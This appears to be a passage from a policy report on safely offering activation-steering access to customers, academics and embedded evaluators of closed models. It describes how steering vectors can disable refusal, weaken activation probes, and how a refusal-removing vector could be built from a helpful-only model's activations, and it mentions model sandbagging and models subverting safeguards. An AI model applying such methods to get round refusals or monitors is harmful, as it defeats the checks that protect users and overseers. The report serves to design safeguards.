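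Microsoft also restricts who may tune a newer model, GPT-5. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model by grading its answers instead of showing it the right ones. In May 2026, Microsoft moved this feature for GPT-5 to what it calls "gated GA", meaning it is a full product but not open to every customer (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic restricted its steering beta in much the same way.

### Saved settings and settings that change

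Whether a provider can apply these checks to steering depends largely on whether the customer has to settle on a configuration before using it.

| | Fine-tuned model | Saved steering setting | Steering chosen for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can inspect beforehand | Training examples | Features and strengths, a vector, or example sentences | Only the list of permitted edits |
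| Testing before use | The finished model | The model with the setting applied | A sample of possible settings |
| How a customer makes a change | Runs another training job | Submits another setting for approval | Edits the next request |
| What the provider can log | Training file, test results, conversations | Setting, test results, conversations | Each edit and its conversation |

People can't read a vector the way they read training examples, but the provider can compare it with known refusal directions in a fraction of a second. Screening training data means inspecting text that may be confidential, which Qi and colleagues list as a drawback. Menu settings raise fewer privacy problems because they contain only feature numbers and strengths.

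A saved setting could go through the same test as a tuned model. The provider would apply it, send the model a few hundred harmful requests, and reject the setting if too many of the answers were harmful. After approval, the customer would send only the setting's name with each request, and the server would reject any other edit. A test the size of the 2023 one takes 330 answers, so testing 1,000 settings a day would take 330,000. If customers could change the setting with every request, the provider would have to generate 330 test answers before each real one, and no provider is likely to accept that cost or delay.

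To avoid slowing customers' trial and error, the provider could let them experiment first and require approval only for the setting they want to use in their product. But someone who wants harmful answers could get them while experimenting, so the provider would still need a backstop classifier during that stage.

The test also has to match how the customer will use the model. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the system prompt, so a provider should test a setting with the customer's own system prompt and retest if the prompt changes. It should also retest if the customer wants to steer a tuned model. Yu and colleagues found that a model's refusal direction moves as its weights change, so a projection filter built for the original model may remove the wrong component from vectors for the tuned one.

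The speed of steering helps both the provider and an attacker. A provider can switch off a dangerous setting immediately and leave the customer with the original model. It can also disable a tuned model, because the customer uses it through the provider's servers. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download models they have tuned through its hosted service. An attacker who tunes a model must upload a file, wait for training and pass the test before trying the result. With a steering interface that doesn't test settings first, an attacker could try 720 settings in an hour at five seconds per request.

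Logging every edit would take little storage. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a million different vectors a day would add up to about 8 gigabytes. Some providers deliberately keep less. Microsoft stores only the final verdict from its safety evaluation, not the training data it evaluated. When steering changes with every request, the provider would have to rely more on the log because it has no test result. It could pick suspicious edits from the log and run the full test on them later, but by then the user would already have the answers.

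## Steering access for vetted researchers and evaluators

A provider can also restrict who may steer, instead of which vectors they use. Anthropic screened applicants for its 2024 beta, and Goodfire let safety researchers request features it had removed. Outside evaluators, who test new models for dangerous abilities and other faults, are now the more important group. Some of them already use closed models without refusals to disable, which changes how much risk steering would add.

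### The case for deeper access

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers but can't see activations or weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box audits miss failures. With access to a model's internals, an auditor can attack it more forcefully, study how it produces an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the range of possible inputs is too large to cover efficiently by sampling, so black-box results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses.

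The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues support this view, because attacks on activations or weights recovered far more hazardous knowledge than text attacks did. An auditor who could only use prompts might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed researchers about the access they need. They distinguish between sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Steering is a form of modification. Insufficient access often held researchers back, but their needs varied greatly between fields, so Bucknall and Trager favour research APIs that give each project only the access it needs. Measuring how often a closed model refuses would require only prompts and answers, while testing its projection filter would require submitting vectors.

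*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it is less risky than deeper access and shows the auditor how the system would behave in practice. The second reason holds if customers can send only text. If they can also steer the model, they can put it into states that no prompt produces, so an audit by prompting covers only part of what they can do.

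### The case for caution

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that outside access could lead to intellectual property theft, model manipulation and weaponisation by adversaries. It recommends time-limited access and provides a matrix for matching types of access to their risks.

Developers seem to worry most about trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

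Steering access would probably add to this worry. A user has to know how many numbers a vector should contain to upload one, and choosing where to add it reveals something about the model's layers. Both are details of the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from its most trusted evaluators. A menu of features would reveal less, because the server can look up the vectors itself.

### What the EU's code asks for

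In July 2025, the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to a model. Where appropriate, that access covers the model's activations, its gradients, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories must also consider the security risks of deeper access.

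Access to activations most naturally means reading them, so a signatory could probably meet this commitment without letting anyone steer the model. "Where appropriate" also leaves the developer considerable discretion. During drafting, an industry submission objected that unrestricted access for evaluators went far beyond existing practice.

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. The online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

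### Who has received models without refusals

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that its developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Evaluators use these versions to measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. *Expanding External Access* counts helpful-only models and disabled classifiers as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only the model's output. Access to a helpful-only model therefore doesn't by itself let an evaluator read or change activations.

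This seems to have been the usual arrangement at OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks used models both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI also invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model when it assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Several other organisations could read models' chains of thought, which helped them look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). OpenAI doesn't mention anyone reading or editing activations.

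Government institutes had similar access. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute received model variants with some protections lifted while it tested safeguards against biological misuse. Its US counterpart, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent. However, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work as a search for security flaws in the product, where refusal matters much less.

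### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work at an AI developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR's staff may be able to steer Claude if Anthropic's risk teams can, but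 Reuters doesn't mention steering.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and model checkpoints (copies saved during training). Running a checkpoint with its source code makes it technically possible to edit the model's activations, but whether the assessors may do so depends on the agreed scope.

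Goodfire is the most likely of the four to do so, given its history with steering services. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms at length. Under those terms, Goodfire is to "analyze model internals" to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. Debugging might well involve testing a suspected cause by changing it, but the quoted terms don't mention edits.

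The other projects have narrower subjects. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests during a six-week stay, and Apollo Research is looking for signs that models subvert their safeguards. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

thezvi argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge, since the projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The shortfall matters for steering too. Full employee-like access would probably have included whatever steering tools OpenAI's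 researchers use, whereas under a negotiated scope each assessor has to ask for them.

### How much steering would add

An evaluator who already has a helpful-only model should gain little capacity for misuse from steering it. In a made-up example, an ordinary model answers 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and the helpful-only version answers 980. If steering raises both figures to 990, an academic with the ordinary model gets 970 more harmful answers, while the evaluator gets 10 more.

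The argument holds for refusal, but developers control refusal training and classifiers separately. An evaluator may have a helpful-only model with the classifiers still running, and steering could then weaken a probe that reads the edited activations.

| What the user already has | What steering could add for someone seeking harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, classifiers on | Weaker refusal, and perhaps a weaker activation probe |
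| Ordinary model, classifiers off | Weaker refusal, with no backstop |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers on | Perhaps a weaker activation probe |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | Little, unless steering also improves the answers |

Steering might improve a helpful-only model's answers if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who found a direction that made it try harder would learn something important about its real abilities, and a malicious user who applied the same direction would get better help. No study described in the earlier sections measures this effect in a helpful-only model.

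The argument also leaves out what an evaluator could pass on to others. Someone who can read activations in both the ordinary and the helpful-only version could average the activations in each and subtract one average from the other. The emergent misalignment experiments made effective steering vectors from a fine-tuned model in much the same way, so the resulting vector might well disable refusal in the ordinary version. An evaluator with the helpful-only version wouldn't need this vector, but a customer who can steer the ordinary version could use it. A provider that offers steering to both evaluators and customers therefore has to control which vectors and activations leave the evaluator's workspace.

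The added misuse risk from giving academics steering access depends on the model. Steering an open-weight model through a service like NDIF allows almost nothing that a downloaded copy doesn't. The added risk would also be small for an older closed model that contains no more information about dangerous subjects than open models do. A provider could start with such a model, which would let researchers check whether results from small open models hold for a closed one.

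The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. If each account has a 0.1% chance of theft or misuse in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 0.6% with six accounts and 63% with a thousand. Even careful vetting can't make a large academic programme as safe as a small team of evaluators, so academics will probably need stricter technical limits than evaluators.

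### Conditions of access

Providers can attach several conditions to steering access, but most of them do more to protect confidential information than to prevent harmful answers.

| Condition | Effect on disabled refusal | Other risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Makes access by an attacker less likely | Spying by rivals or foreign states |
| Approved experiments | Can prevent it, if the server enforces the plan | Unnecessary exposure of confidential details |
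| Logging of every edit | Allows the provider to find it and cut off access | Leaks, by showing who saw what |
| Secure environment | Makes harmful answers harder to copy, but doesn't stop them | Theft of weights, activations and code |
| Output review | Can withhold harmful answers before anyone reads them | Publication of trade secrets |

**Identity checks.** *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, supports vetting researchers before giving them access to sensitive parts of a system, then monitoring and limiting that access. Vetting is the only condition in the table that applies before the user has an account, and it doesn't stop someone who has stolen an approved researcher's login.

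A written plan of approved experiments keeps an honest researcher from drifting into riskier work, but the server must reject everything outside the plan to stop a dishonest one. The plan could limit prompts instead of vectors. If a researcher may upload any vector but send only the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which are already public, disabling refusal mostly yields answers to those requests. A researcher could still get around this limit, because a vector can also influence what the model writes about, as Anthropic's scam-email feature did.

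The server could also withhold the model's answers and return only scores. A researcher measuring attack success rates needs to know how many answers were harmful, which an automatic judge can count. A few people would still have to check the judge, as Korznikov and colleagues did with 100 answers, but they could do that on the provider's premises. This arrangement would suit most of the refusal experiments on open models described earlier. It wouldn't suit an evaluator who needs to find out whether a model's answers would help an expert build a weapon.

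Logs are most useful when they record each edit with its prompt and answer, since a vector alone is rarely enough to tell what someone used it for. But evaluators may not accept this logging. OpenAI offers some of them zero data retention, meaning it keeps none of their test data. Evaluators have good reason to want this, because later models trained on their questions could score well without being any safer.

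An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after an alarm. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that governments create an independently mediated access programme for researchers, which could do this and also choose the participants. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens independence.

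**Secure environments.** In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Anthropic and OpenAI have since hosted outsiders in their offices, so it is now feasible for at least a few trusted teams. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls than remote testing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's hardware and keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

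Secure rooms are good at preventing researchers from taking a large file of model weights, but much worse at containing a short harmful answer, which a person can remember. If the model in the room no longer refuses harmful requests, the provider has to trust the people there not to misuse its answers.

**Output review.** Companies mostly review what evaluators publish, not the model outputs they see. Contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 required its written approval before publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Such terms would keep a harmful answer out of a public report, but the tester would already have read it. To deal with disabled refusal, outputs have to be checked before they reach the user, as a backstop classifier does.

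Letting providers review publications also conflicts with evaluators' independence. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text. Similar terms for steering access could let a provider withhold a vector that disables refusal but leave the evaluator free to report that it exists and how often it worked.
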